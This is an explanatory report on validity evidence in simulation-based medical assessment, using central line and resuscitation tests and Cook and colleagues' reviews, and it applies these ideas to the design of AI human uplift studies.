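# Validity evidence in simulation-based assessment research, and what it implies for AI uplift studies

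## Simulation tests, validity evidence and AI uplift studies

Simulation-based assessment means scoring a person's performance on an imitation of a real task. Medical schools and hospitals use it because a trainee can make mistakes on a plastic torso without hurting anyone. Educators use the scores to make decisions, such as whether a trainee may start working on patients, so they need to check what a score means. They do this by collecting validity evidence, which is data that support or undermine a particular interpretation or use of a score.

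In one common test of this kind, a trainee inserts a central venous line into a mannequin while an examiner ticks off the steps on a checklist. The line is a thin tube that doctors thread into a large vein in the neck, chest or groin. To insert it, the trainee punctures the vein with a needle, feeds a flexible guidewire through the needle, removes the needle, slides the tube in over the wire and then pulls the wire out. Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, gave such a test to 34 first-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at the end of a two-hour simulator session. Two trained evaluators scored a video of each attempt with a ten-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. On the global rating scale, they judged broad qualities such as instrument handling, as well as the trainee's overall ability to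 do the procedure independently.

On that overall rating, 13 of the 34 residents were not competent. Eleven of the 13 had still scored 80% or more on the checklists. Of these eleven, five had seriously breached sterile technique, four had lost control of the guidewire (for a median of 35 seconds), and two had made more than six attempts at the vein. The longer checklist included an item about never letting go of the guidewire, but it had the same weight as every other item, so a trainee who let go of the wire and did everything else right would score 20 out of 21, or 95%.

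This doesn't mean the checklists were bad tests. The overall rating was also a judgement, and the two evaluators agreed only moderately about who was competent (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement expected by chance). Every resident they rated competent had scored at least 80% on the checklists, so a score below 80% was a good reason to send someone back for more practice, though a higher score was poor evidence that someone was competent.

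### Validity belongs to a use of a score

The same checklist score can therefore be sound for one purpose and unsound for another. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of test scores and the actions people base on that meaning, not of the test itself. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) use the prostate-specific antigen blood test to show medical educators that validity depends on the decision being made and the people being tested. The test's results are highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and the biopsies that follow do harm. It remains useful for monitoring men who already have a diagnosis.

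Psychologists used to hold the classical view, which divided validity into types. A test had content validity if its items were a relevant and representative sample of the tasks in question. It had criterion validity if its scores correlated with some definitive measure of the same thing. Where no definitive measure existed, psychologists used construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A test had construct validity if its scores varied as a theory of the underlying trait (the "construct") predicted. Testing Standards' *History of the Standards* lists six documents guiding the development and use of tests, starting with technical recommendations the American Psychological Association published in 1954.

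Messick objected that people treated these types as separate and substitutable, which let a test developer pick the most convenient one and stop there. He combined all three into a single concept, in which every kind of evidence bears on what the scores mean and whether that meaning justifies acting on them. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as when a line-placement checklist has no items on sterility. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. Scores may also partly reflect something other than the construct, which is construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a resident who has practised all afternoon on one torso may do well because the torso is familiar.

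The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, adopted this unified view in 1999 and kept it in the 2014 edition. Anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated must therefore justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary, as the California State Personnel Board notes in a summary of the *Standards*.

### The five sources of evidence

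The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence instead of types of validity. The sources are content, response process, internal structure, relations with other variables, and consequences. The line-placement test provides an example of each.

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks and items reflect what the assessor wants to measure. Ma and colleagues gathered it in a typical way, by asking a panel of five specialists to agree on the items in their checklists. Content evidence can also count against a test. In *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2014) reviewed 25 published tools for this procedure and found that on average 11% of the items on simulator checklists dealt with infection control, compared with 60% on checklists for use with real patients. Part of the gap arose because some of the bedside checklists were made only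 for nurses to record infection risks. Still, an educator who borrows a simulator checklist may get one that barely covers infection, a main way the procedure harms patients.

Response process evidence shows whether what examinees and raters do matches what the test is supposed to measure. Ma (2014), in *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization*, checked whether raters working from video could see what they had to rate. In 17 videos (94%), the camera had not fully captured how the trainee handled the sterile drape, and in nine of them this seemed to matter for the rating. Researchers can also ask examinees to think aloud, or check for cheating. It helps to distinguish such data from procedures like the three hours of rater training in Ma and colleagues' 2011 study, which ought to improve the response process but don't show whether it worked.

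Internal structure evidence is about how well items, tasks and raters agree with one another. Most of it concerns reliability, which is how far a score would stay the same if something irrelevant changed, such as the rater or which of several equivalent tasks the trainee got. In the study of 34 residents, the two evaluators' total scores on the ten-item checklist had a high correlation of 0.88. Agreement on single items was less consistent, with a kappa of only 0.39 for whether the trainee had inserted the needle at the correct angle.

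The fourth source, relations with other variables, covers associations between the scores and anything outside the test, such as training level, another test, or the care that patients receive. The most familiar example is the expert–novice comparison, which checks whether people with more training score higher. Ma and colleagues ran a more informative analysis. They found that the global ratings reflected two distinct things, technical ability and safety, and compared each with the checklist scores. The correlations with technical ability were 0.49 and 0.43. The correlations with safety were −0.17 and −0.13, neither distinguishable from zero in a sample this small, so there was no sign that the checklists measured safety.

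Consequences evidence concerns the effects of using the assessment, such as whether residents who failed benefited from their extra practice, or whether patients had fewer infections after the hospital introduced the test. Researchers also include the soundness of the pass mark in this category, because the pass mark determines who experiences which consequences.

Pass marks for line placement vary widely. *Procedural competence in internal medicine residents* (2009) used the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a trainee at the threshold of competence would perform on each item and add up the estimates. The resulting standard was 17 major and five minor steps on a 24-item checklist, and none of the residents whom faculty rated competent overall met it. Residents in *Evaluating the effects of comprehensive simulation on central venous catheterization training* (2024) had to pass all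 24 yes-or-no items before supervised work with patients. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Central Venous Access Procedural Checklist* (2014) lets the examiner correct errors on some items but requires a full retest for an error on any other. These rules would pass different people, and only evidence about what happens afterwards could show which is best.

### Kane's four inferences

A list of five sources is useful for spotting missing evidence, but it gives little help in deciding what to collect first. Cook and Hatala see this as its main shortcoming and turn to the measurement theorist Michael Kane for a remedy. Kane starts from the decision and works through the four steps needed to reach it from an observed performance.

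Suppose a resident places one line on one mannequin, gets 20 ticks out of 21, and the hospital lets the resident place lines alone. Four steps link the performance to that decision. The first, scoring, assumes that 20 out of 21 is a fair record of what the resident did. The second, generalisation, goes from that score to how the resident would score across the whole range of test conditions, with other raters, attempts and simulated anatomies. The third, extrapolation, goes from performance in the test to performance with real patients. The last, the decision, assumes that letting people who perform at this level work alone does more good than harm.

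The two frameworks overlap, and for the line-placement test they fit together roughly like this:

| Inference | What the hospital assumes | Main sources of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The ticks capture what mattered in the performance | Content, response process |
| Generalisation | Other raters, attempts and mannequins would give a similar score | Internal structure, plus content (how widely the test samples tasks) |
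| Extrapolation | Residents who do well on the mannequin do well on patients | Relations with other variables |
| Decision | Acting on the score helps patients and trainees more than it harms them | Consequences |

The five sources of evidence don't match Kane's four inferences exactly. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding distinct abilities behind a set of ratings, counts as internal structure in the five-source scheme, but Cook and Hatala list it under extrapolation in Kane's. They advise newcomers not to try to match the two sets of concepts while learning them. For most purposes, though, the five sources can be used as a list of the kinds of evidence, and the four inferences show where in the reasoning each piece is needed.

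Kane's approach adds the idea that a validity argument is a chain of inferences from observed performance to decision, with evidence for each link. Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. If someone who dropped the guidewire still scores 95% under the scoring rule, near-perfect agreement between raters only means that they will reliably give that person 95%. Kane also wants assessors to write the chain down before they collect data, so that they test the most doubtful assumption and not just the easiest one.

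Cook and Hatala imagine a teacher who wants to know whether first-year residents are ready to attempt a lumbar puncture (inserting a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid) on a patient under supervision. The teacher finds a published checklist. Earlier studies offer reasonable evidence for scoring and generalisation. The evidence for extrapolation has a gap, because nobody has directly compared scores on the simulator with performance on patients, and there is only limited evidence about the effects of using the test. Cook and Hatala judge this good enough because a supervisor will be present. The same evidence for the same checklist would be insufficient if the decision were whether to certify neurologists for independent practice.

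### Human uplift studies

Research on AI safety has a similar problem. A human uplift study measures how access to AI changes people's performance on a task, compared with people who lack it. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random. In studies of chemical and biological risks, the comparison group often has ordinary internet access but no AI, according to the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). AI companies, government bodies, universities and independent research institutes all conduct or commission uplift studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and an Anthropic laboratory study with eight. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026)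 interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of these studies focused on biology, and seven looked at least partly at how AI might help someone do serious harm. Others dealt with subjects such as software engineering and medicine. Results from uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

When a task is dangerous, researchers can't let participants carry it out for real, so they use a substitute, such as a written plan that experts grade, a set of questions, or a harmless laboratory procedure that calls on similar skills. The outcome measure, which is the score or success criterion used to compare the groups, then stands in for a real-world capability, much as a checklist score on a mannequin stands in for safe work on patients. Discussing a cybersecurity study, one of the experts whom Paskov and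 colleagues interviewed questioned the value of unrealistic tasks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

Randomisation does not solve this. If it works, it shows that access to AI caused the difference in scores, but not what the scores mean. Trial methodologists call this internal validity (not to be confused with internal structure, which is about agreement among items and raters). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes both of Messick's threats in this setting. An outcome may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or AI may raise scores by making answers longer and more fluent. In either case, the trial could find a real effect on scores even if no one had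 become more capable. A trial could also understate a gain in capability if its measure misses the part of the task where AI helps most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends taking several well-defined measurements at key points in a procedure, rather than relying on a single verdict of success or failure.

Uplift studies also inform a different kind of decision. A hospital uses a score to decide about the person who took the test, while a developer or regulator uses the difference between two groups' scores to decide about an AI model. That decision could affect many people who took no part in the study. Cook and Hatala hold that higher-stakes assessments need more and broader evidence, and by that standard uplift studies need a good deal of it.

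In medical simulation, reviewers have found plenty of data on agreement between raters and on differences between experts and novices, but much less on how examinees and raters arrive at scores, on links to patient care and on the effects of using the tests. Finding out whether uplift studies have the same gaps requires an evidence profile for each study, which records which of the five sources the researchers support with data, which they cover only by describing a procedure, and which they leave out. The profiles can also help identify what further evidence a developer or regulator would need before relying on an uplift result.

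## How reviewers counted validity evidence in medical simulation, and what they found

The view that medical simulation has plenty of some kinds of validity evidence and little of others rests mainly on two reviews by David Cook, a physician and education researcher at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and his colleagues. Both reviews drew on the same search. *Technology-enhanced simulation to assess health professionals* (2013) covered every study the search found. In *What counts as validity evidence?* (2013), Cook, Zendejas and colleagues recorded in detail the evidence offered by about half of those studies. Their percentages depend heavily on what they agreed to count as evidence.

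### From 10,911 articles to 217 studies

The reviewers searched MEDLINE, ERIC, Scopus and other databases for articles in any language, with no start date, up to 11 May 2011. They looked for original research whose stated purpose was to evaluate a tool for assessing people in the health professions, from students to practising specialists. The tool had to use "technology-enhanced simulation", a device that the learner physically handles to imitate some part of clinical care. Examples include a mannequin for practising line placement and a virtual-reality trainer for keyhole surgery.

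The search produced 10,911 potentially relevant articles. Two reviewers read each title and abstract, checked the full text when unsure, and settled disagreements by consensus. This left 417 studies.

All 417 studies set out to evaluate an assessment, but 19 reported no validity evidence and 181 reported evidence from only one of the five sources. The reviewers coded in detail only the remaining 217, which reported evidence from two or more. Their main aim was to show other educators what each kind of evidence looks like in practice, and studies with more evidence offered more examples. The selection was sensible for that purpose, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how common each kind of evidence is. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their figures make the field look better than it is.

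The 217 studies had a median of 32 trainees, and only 43 involved more than one institution. Nearly a quarter either lost more than half their participants before follow-up or didn't report how many they lost. Keyhole surgery was the most common subject (63 studies), followed by other surgery (51) and resuscitation and trauma care (35). Only six studies dealt with access to blood vessels, the category that includes central lines.

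### What the reviewers accepted as evidence

For each of the five sources, the reviewers listed specific kinds of data that would count as evidence. They started from the theoretical literature and added to the lists as they read. Two people coded each study independently. If a study used several assessment tools, they coded only the one with the strongest evidence, which again favours the field.

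Reviewers accepted a description of how the researchers built the test as content evidence. A study got credit if the researchers had convened an expert panel, adapted an instrument that others had validated, piloted and revised their items, or worked from clinical guidelines or a test blueprint (a plan of what the test should cover). Citing content evidence from an earlier publication was not enough.

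The reviewers credited response process evidence only when a study reported data. Several studies reported training their raters, but the reviewers gave no credit for this, reasoning that the training might not have worked. One study that did earn credit, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004), tested how residents managed difficult airways and compared observers trained in rating crisis management with an untrained observer. The trained observers' scores correlated with each other at 0.43. The untrained observer gave significantly lower scores, which had almost no correlation with theirs (0.09 and −0.01).

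The reviewers counted a pass mark as consequences evidence only if the researchers had used an established procedure, such as the Angoff method, or had described their own, such as taking experienced surgeons as the benchmark. They rejected pass marks set "by group consensus" with no further details (three studies), pass marks borrowed from elsewhere without a check in the new setting (three), and pass marks given without explanation (13). In total, they rejected the pass marks in 19 studies and accepted them in 14.

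The reviewers therefore required less for content evidence than for response process evidence. They counted a panel's agreement on checklist items as content evidence but didn't count rater training as response process evidence, though both should improve a test. This is defensible because a description of how a test was made is direct evidence about its content, while learning what happens when people take or score it requires observing them. Still, these counting rules explain part of the gap between the two categories in the results.

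Reviewers have differed on what counts as response process evidence. Cook and Hatala themselves later listed rater training as an example. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a much later review, found response process evidence in 19 of 24 publications, making it the best-supported source. Its examples of stronger studies include some with rater calibration and standardised administration. The same literature can therefore appear to have plenty of response process evidence or almost none, depending on whether reviewers count procedures as well as data. For uplift studies, this is a reason to record "procedure described only" separately from "data reported".

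### The profile of the 217 studies

The table below shows Cook and colleagues' results, with the most common form of each kind of evidence. The last column gives the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures agreement between the coders and is read on the same scale as kappa.

| Source of evidence | Studies (of 217) | Share | Most common form | Coder agreement (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
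| Relations with other variables | 204 | 94% | Scores compared with training level or another learner characteristic (168) | 0.82 |
| Internal structure | 165 | 76% | Agreement between raters (117) | 0.84 |
| Content | 137 | 63% | Expert panel (79) | 0.71 |
| Consequences | 20 | 9% | Method of setting the pass mark (14) | 0.65 |
| Response process | 13 | 6% | Analysis of why raters disagreed or made errors (5) | 0.35 |

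A study needed only one item of evidence to count towards a source. This matters most for the 94%, because relations with other variables is a very broad category. It includes a comparison of surgeons with students, and it also includes a correlation between simulator scores and work on real patients. A hospital deciding whom to let loose on patients would care far more about the second. The breakdown is as follows (some studies appear in more than one row):

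| What researchers compared simulator scores with | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A learner characteristic, usually training level | 168 | 77% |
| Another measure from the same simulator, within a month | 60 | 28% |
| A written, oral or computer exam, within a month | 23 | 11% |
| A different simulator or an actor playing a patient, within a month | 15 | 7% |
| Performance with real patients, within a month | 11 | 5% |
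| Performance with real patients, a month or more later | 6 | 3% |

Most of the 168 studies in the top row simply compared experts with novices, such as experienced surgeons with first-year residents. Such comparisons are weak evidence because experts differ from novices in many ways besides the skill in question. Only 102 studies compared simulator scores with a separate measure. Since 204 studies had some evidence in this category, the other half must have relied on learner characteristics alone.

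Even when studies used a separate measure, it was usually a second score from the same simulator, such as the time taken alongside a checklist score. A strong correlation between the two would be reassuring only if one of them were already known to reflect skill with patients.

That leaves the 11 studies that compared simulator scores with performance on real patients at around the same time, and the six that did so later. At most three studies used both a concurrent and a delayed measure of any kind, so between 14 and 17 studies, or 6% to 8% of the total, had a patient-care measure. This is about as rare as evidence on response process or consequences. Evidence about real care is therefore scarce even within the category that looks best supplied, which the headline figure of 94% doesn't show. These studies also measured how clinicians performed with patients, which isn't quite the same as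 how the patients fared.

Evidence on internal structure was also uneven. Of the 217 studies, 117 reported whether different raters gave similar scores, but only 40, fewer than one in five, reported whether trainees scored similarly across different stations or tasks. Yet Cook and Hatala say that studies of health professions assessment repeatedly find that performance on one task does not predict performance on another. If so, whether a trainee would do as well on a different case is a bigger concern for most tests than whether raters agree. Only 15 studies used generalisability theory, which simultaneously estimates how much raters, tasks and items each contribute to the variation in scores.

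### The 13 and the 20

Response process evidence was among the rarest kinds, appearing in only 13 studies. Five of these analysed why raters had disagreed or made errors, four reported on the security or integrity of the data, and two reported problems with video recording. One examined the effect of rater training, and one justified combining different measures into a single score. The reviewers had expected to find studies that asked raters to think aloud while scoring, since theorists often recommend it, but they found none.

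The reviewers classed over half of this evidence as evidence against validity, including the analyses of rater errors and the video problems, although the researchers often suggested ways to fix the fault. Van der Heide and colleagues (2006), for example, found poor agreement (a kappa below 0.50) on 11 items in a test of newborn resuscitation. They then looked for the cause and found that some events were hard to see on the videotape, and that for other items the raters had no clear criteria for awarding the mark. Researchers probably look into the response process mostly when reliability is lower than they hoped. If so, they may not examine a test with good agreement between raters, even when all the raters are missing the same thing.

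Of the 217 studies, 20 were counted as having consequences evidence, but only two looked at an expected effect of the test on students or patients, and none reported an unexpected one. Fourteen of the 20 were counted because they described how they had set a pass mark (Cook and colleagues give the split between established and home-made methods as six and eight in one place and five and nine in another). Three compared the number of people who passed with the number they had expected to pass, and one considered whether a difference between two groups of learners might mean that the scores were unsound.

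One of those two shows how modest such evidence can be. Stefanidis and colleagues (2009) had trainees practise a keyhole surgery task until they matched experts on speed and on how economically and smoothly they moved, to see whether measuring movement made a difference. It did for four participants, who trained for an average of 25 extra repetitions because they had not yet met the movement standard. This gives educators useful evidence of how measuring movement affects the length of training, but not of whether the extra practice helped patients.

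A more lenient rule on pass marks wouldn't have changed the result much. If the reviewers had accepted all 19 of the pass marks they rejected, at most 39 studies (18%) would have counted as reporting evidence of consequences. Nearly all of that evidence would still have been about where the pass mark was set, and only the same two studies would have covered what happened to people afterwards.

### How far the coders agreed

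By ICC, the coders agreed well on the three common sources and poorly on response process when they first sorted the studies. The ICC was 0.34 for response process and 0.56 for consequences, and the other ICCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. However, the coders gave the same answer about response process for 95% of the studies.

Both numbers can be right, because two coders will agree most of the time by chance if nearly every answer is "no", and coefficients of this kind exclude chance agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with kappa, a similar coefficient. Two examiners judged from 60 eyes whether animals were fit for breeding, and agreed on 53 (88%). Because 52 of those agreements were a "yes", kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the data so that 27 of the agreements were "yes" and 26 were "no", kappa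 rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%. Cook and Reed (2015), in *Appraising the Quality of Medical Education Research Methods*, found the same pattern when reviewers rated the quality of education studies. Most of the low coefficients occurred where the ratings hardly varied, and raw agreement was usually good.

Suppose two coders read 217 studies, both find response process evidence in three of them, and disagree about another ten. They would agree on 95% of the studies but have a kappa of 0.35. Coders who disagree about one study in twenty can't be overlooking a large body of evidence, so by these rules response process evidence really was rare. But the coders in this example disagree about ten of the 13 studies in which either found any, so the 6% figure is too rough for its difference from the 9% for consequences to mean much.

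Cook and colleagues suggest that the original studies rarely labelled such evidence explicitly, and that their own definitions may have been too loose or their coders' training may have included too few examples. They resolved every disagreement by consensus. The decision to exclude rater training probably affected the total more than any coder's error did, and an agreement statistic can't detect the effect of a rule that both coders follow.

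### What the other 200 studies add

The profile above leaves out the 200 studies with one source of evidence or none. Cook and Hatala give counts for all 417, and the 2013 review adds that 124 reported agreement between raters. Comparing these counts with the detailed coding shows how much stronger the field's validity evidence looks when those 200 studies are left out. The last column is a subtraction and assumes that the reviewers counted the same way both times.

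| Evidence | All 417 studies | The 217 coded in detail | The other 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by trainee experience | 306 (73%) | 168 (77%) | 138 |
| Reliability of any kind | 163 (39%) | 153 (71%) | 10 |
| Agreement between raters | 124 (30%) | 117 (54%) | 7 |
| Content | 142 (34%) | 137 (63%) | 5 |
| Relation to a separate measure | 128 (31%) | 102 (47%) | 26 |

The share of studies with content evidence falls from 63% to 34% when the weaker studies are included, and the share with reliability data falls from 71% to 39%. The share with an expert–novice comparison hardly changes, because the weaker studies had that too. In 138 of the weaker studies, a third of all the studies that set out to evaluate a simulation-based assessment, the only evidence was that more experienced people got higher scores.

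The same arithmetic suggests that response process evidence appeared in roughly 3% or 4% of all 417 studies, and consequences evidence in roughly 5%. Of the 181 studies with a single source of evidence, 138 had only an expert–novice comparison, 26 had a separate measure, ten had reliability data and five had content evidence. That leaves at most two that could have relied on response process or consequences.

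### Few studies planned for a decision

Cook and colleagues also used a simplified version of Kane's scheme to check whether researchers had made a validity argument. They looked for a statement of what the scores were supposed to mean, an explanation of how the evidence would connect performance to that meaning, and an explanation of how the meaning would support a decision. They noted whether each explanation came before or after the results.

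Most of the 217 studies (86%) named the skill they meant to measure, such as laparoscopic surgery or team leadership. Fewer (64%) explained in advance how their evidence would support interpreting the scores as a measure of that skill. Only 11 (5%) said in advance how to use the scores to make a decision. After the results, that number rose to 41 (19%), so most of the researchers who discussed decisions had not said beforehand what the scores would need to show.

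Researchers who decide how scores will be used before they collect data can set a test that the assessment might fail. For example, if they plan to let residents who pass work on patients, scores must predict safe work on patients. If they instead consider uses only at the end, they will tend to find one that fits the data they already have. Even among the 139 studies that explained their plans in advance, 100 proposed to rely on a difference between trainees at different levels, which is an easy test to pass.

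Few researchers used a framework that might have prompted them to do more. Only six of the 217 studies referred to the five sources of evidence, which had been in the *Standards* since 1999, though some of the studies were older than that. None mentioned Kane. Seventy-five used the classical view of validity, and 76 used only part of it or some other limited scheme. Nine mentioned only reliability, and 51 had no framework. When researchers wrote "construct validity" in these papers, they nearly always meant that experts had outscored novices, a much narrower idea than Messick's.

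### Study quality and the limits of a tally

Counting evidence does not show how well researchers collected it. In the 2013 review, Cook's team also rated the studies' risk of bias, using a tool originally designed for studies of diagnostic tests. They judged most of the 217 studies to be at high or unclear risk because of how the researchers had chosen participants or run the test. "Unclear" means a paper gave too little detail for a judgement, so some of these studies may have been sounder than their papers suggest.

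The comparison with diagnostic tests helps explain the rating. According to the tool's background document, *QUADAS-2* (2022), researchers should enrol all eligible patients suspected of having a disease, or a random sample of them. Comparing people already known to have the disease with people who don't have it leaves out the hard cases, and so may exaggerate the test's accuracy. An expert–novice study has much the same design. It can show that a simulator separates senior surgeons from medical students, but a hospital needs to separate residents who are ready from those who are nearly ready. Reviewers using the tool also check whether the people reading the test already knew the right answer, and whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. In a simulation study, the equivalent faults would be a rater who knows which participants are the experts and a pass mark chosen after seeing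 the scores.

The reviewers rated the general quality of the research with a second checklist, the Medical Education Research Study Quality Instrument, which gives a study up to 18 points. According to Cook and Reed, it awards one point each for evidence of content, internal structure and relations with other variables, and an expert–novice comparison is enough to earn the last. The checklist has no points for evidence on response process or consequences.

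Cook and colleagues did not try to judge the direction or strength of the evidence, or whether any particular test was sound, so neither their quality ratings nor their tally reflects these things. A correlation of 0.1 counted as much as one of 0.8, and evidence against a test counted as much as evidence for it. Under these rules, the study of 34 residents placing central lines would earn credit for content (a panel chose the items), internal structure (the researchers measured agreement between raters) and relations with other variables (they compared the checklists with the global ratings). It would have evidence from three of the five sources, more than most of the 417 studies, even though it found that a high checklist score was poor evidence of competence.

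The tally also depends on what researchers chose to publish. They may have watched raters at work, or followed up the residents who failed, and left this out of the paper. Cook and colleagues suspect that many authors had never heard of the five sources, and people are unlikely to report evidence they don't know is relevant. So a blank in the profile means that the paper reported no evidence of that kind, though someone may have collected it.

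Finally, the search closed in May 2011, so later studies may have a different balance of evidence. The pattern may not have been unique to simulation at the time, though. Cook and colleagues compared their figures with earlier reviews of other assessments in medical education, which had found content evidence in 34% to 55% of studies and internal structure evidence in 40% to 74%. One of those reviews found no strong evidence on response process or consequences in any of its 22 studies. Another, of tools for observing trainees with real patients, found that only one of 55 studies had any response process evidence beyond rater training.

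## What reliability and expert–novice differences can and cannot show

In research on medical simulation, the two most common kinds of validity evidence are agreement between raters and higher scores for experts than for novices. A test can have both and still be useless for deciding which trainees are ready to treat patients. Most of the reasons are arithmetical, and they apply to any test where people rate a performance.

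### Kinds of reliability

In *Medical education assessment*, Tavakol and Brennan (2013) describe reliability as consistency over repeated measurements, so a reliability coefficient depends on what changes between repetitions.

Inter-rater reliability compares different raters' scores for the same performance. Internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, is the extent to which trainees who do well on some items in a test also tend to do well on the others. Test–retest reliability compares two attempts at the same test. Inter-station reliability compares performance on different tasks, such as whether the trainees who handle a collapsed lung well at one station also handle a heart attack well at the next.

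A test can be more reliable by one measure than by another. In *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture*, the simulator's 25 measurements had an internal consistency of 0.81, but trainees' scores on their first and second attempts had a correlation of only 0.66. All 25 measurements of an attempt come from the same few minutes, so one lucky pass of the needle could improve several of them at once. Internal consistency therefore can't show whether a high score reflects the trainee's skill or just one good attempt.

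### Generalisability theory

Each of these coefficients captures only one source of inconsistency, while generalisability theory deals with several together. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012) explains that the theory is basically about how far we can extrapolate from a limited sample of tasks, done under particular conditions, to all the tasks and conditions that the sample came from. The paper calls differences in trainees' ability the signal, and anything else that makes scores vary noise. The method estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the total variance (the average squared distance of scores from their mean).

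Boulet, Murray and colleagues (2003) published a full set of these estimates in *Reliability and Validity of a Simulation-based Acute Care Skills Assessment*. They tested 24 final-year medical students and 13 first-year residents on emergencies simulated with a life-sized mannequin. The ten five-minute scenarios were arranged in two overlapping sets of six, and each trainee did one set. Four raters scored every video against a checklist. The table shows where the variation in scores came from when one rater scored one scenario.

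| Source of variation | What it means | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Some trainees did better overall | 25% | 10% |
| Scenario | Some scenarios were harder for everyone | 13% | 23% |
| Person by scenario | Different trainees did well on different scenarios | 48% | 48% |
| Rater (alone, or combined with person or scenario) | Raters differed in strictness, or about particular trainees or scenarios | 3% | 2% |
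| Residual | Everything else | 11% | 17% |

The choice of rater hardly mattered. The largest variance component by far was the interaction between trainee and scenario, so trainees' rankings changed a good deal from one emergency to the next. Boulet and colleagues were not surprised that a trainee who could treat a collapsed lung might not be able to treat a heart attack.

### How raters can agree on a score that depends on the scenario

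An average over several scenarios and raters contains less noise than a single score. To work out how much less, researchers divide each noise component by the number of scenarios, raters or both that the average covers. In the first set, the variance due to overall differences between people was 87.6. The person-by-scenario variance was 167.2, which comes to 27.9 when divided by six scenarios. The noise from raters' disagreements about particular trainees, together with the residual, came to only 3.0. The proportion of the variance that was signal was therefore:

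87.6 / (87.6 + 27.9 + 3.0) = 0.74

This is the generalisability coefficient, which estimates how consistently the test would rank these trainees if they did six other scenarios with four other raters. Boulet and colleagues also reported an inter-rater reliability of 0.97 for the same scores. Moving one number in the calculation reproduces that figure:

(87.6 + 27.9) / (87.6 + 27.9 + 3.0) = 0.97

The second calculation keeps the six scenarios fixed, so a trainee's particular strengths and weaknesses on those six count as signal, although they are noise if we want to know how the trainee would do in other emergencies. In the second set of scenarios, the gap between the inter-rater reliability (0.95) and the generalisability coefficient (0.53) was even wider.

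Both coefficients are correct. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, uses the term "universe of generalization" for the range of conditions that a decision-maker wants to draw conclusions about. The decision-maker specifies that range. An examiner who cares only about these six emergencies can rely on the 0.97, but a hospital can't, because its patients will arrive with other conditions.

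The 0.74 also leaves out how hard each scenario was. Difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of trainees who all did the same scenarios, but it matters for a pass mark, because someone who gets six hard scenarios may fail for that reason alone. When Boulet and colleagues included scenario difficulty and rater strictness, the coefficients fell to 0.69 and 0.44.

The same estimates show how to improve a test. If the trainees had done 12 scenarios with one rater, instead of six with four raters, the team would have needed half as many ratings, and the generalisability coefficients would have risen from 0.74 to 0.79 and from 0.53 to 0.60, but each trainee would have spent twice as long being tested. If the team had kept all four raters and used a single scenario, the coefficients would have been 0.33 and 0.16, and even an unlimited number of raters would barely have raised them.

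An assessment of 61 anaesthesia specialists, published in 2009, achieved higher reliability by using more scenarios. Each specialist managed eight simulated emergencies during surgery, two raters scored the performances, and the reliability coefficient was 0.80. Most of the variation in scores still came from differences in the scenarios' difficulty and from individuals doing well on one scenario and badly on another. By the standard formula for shortening a test, a single scenario would have had a coefficient of about 0.33.

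### Reliability also depends on who takes the test

Boulet and colleagues' two sets of scenarios had very different reliability coefficients, but the typical error in a trainee's average score was about the same in both (5.6 and 5.1 percentage points). The second set had a lower coefficient mainly because the trainees who took it differed less from one another overall.

Dagnone, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees*, found a similar problem when they gave three simulated resuscitations to 98 trainees at five Canadian centres. The three raters who scored each trainee agreed closely (median 0.89). The researchers estimated that with six scenarios and one rater, the reliability coefficient would be between 0.83 and 0.91 at three of the centres. At Toronto and Calgary, adding scenarios helped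 little, and the estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.76. The researchers attributed this to how similar the trainees there were to one another.

This matters because educators usually have to choose among people who are much alike, such as residents in the same year. A coefficient from a more varied group will make the test look more reliable than it is for that purpose. (In an uplift study, unreliable scores can also obscure the effect of AI.)

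Even a reliability coefficient of 1 would not show what the test measures. A trainee's ease with mannequins, for example, carries over from one scenario to the next, so it counts as signal. To separate it from clinical skill, researchers have to compare the scores with something outside the test, most often whether the test-taker is an expert or a novice.

### Why a difference between experts and novices proves little

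Cook and Hatala imagine a test meant to measure suturing (stitching wounds) that actually measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would almost certainly outscore third-year medical students on it. The researcher might conclude that the test measures suturing, and the scores would not reveal the mistake, because senior doctors are better at both skills. Geoff Norman, Bloch's co-author, has remarked that grey hair and baldness would also be good measures of surgical expertise by this standard.

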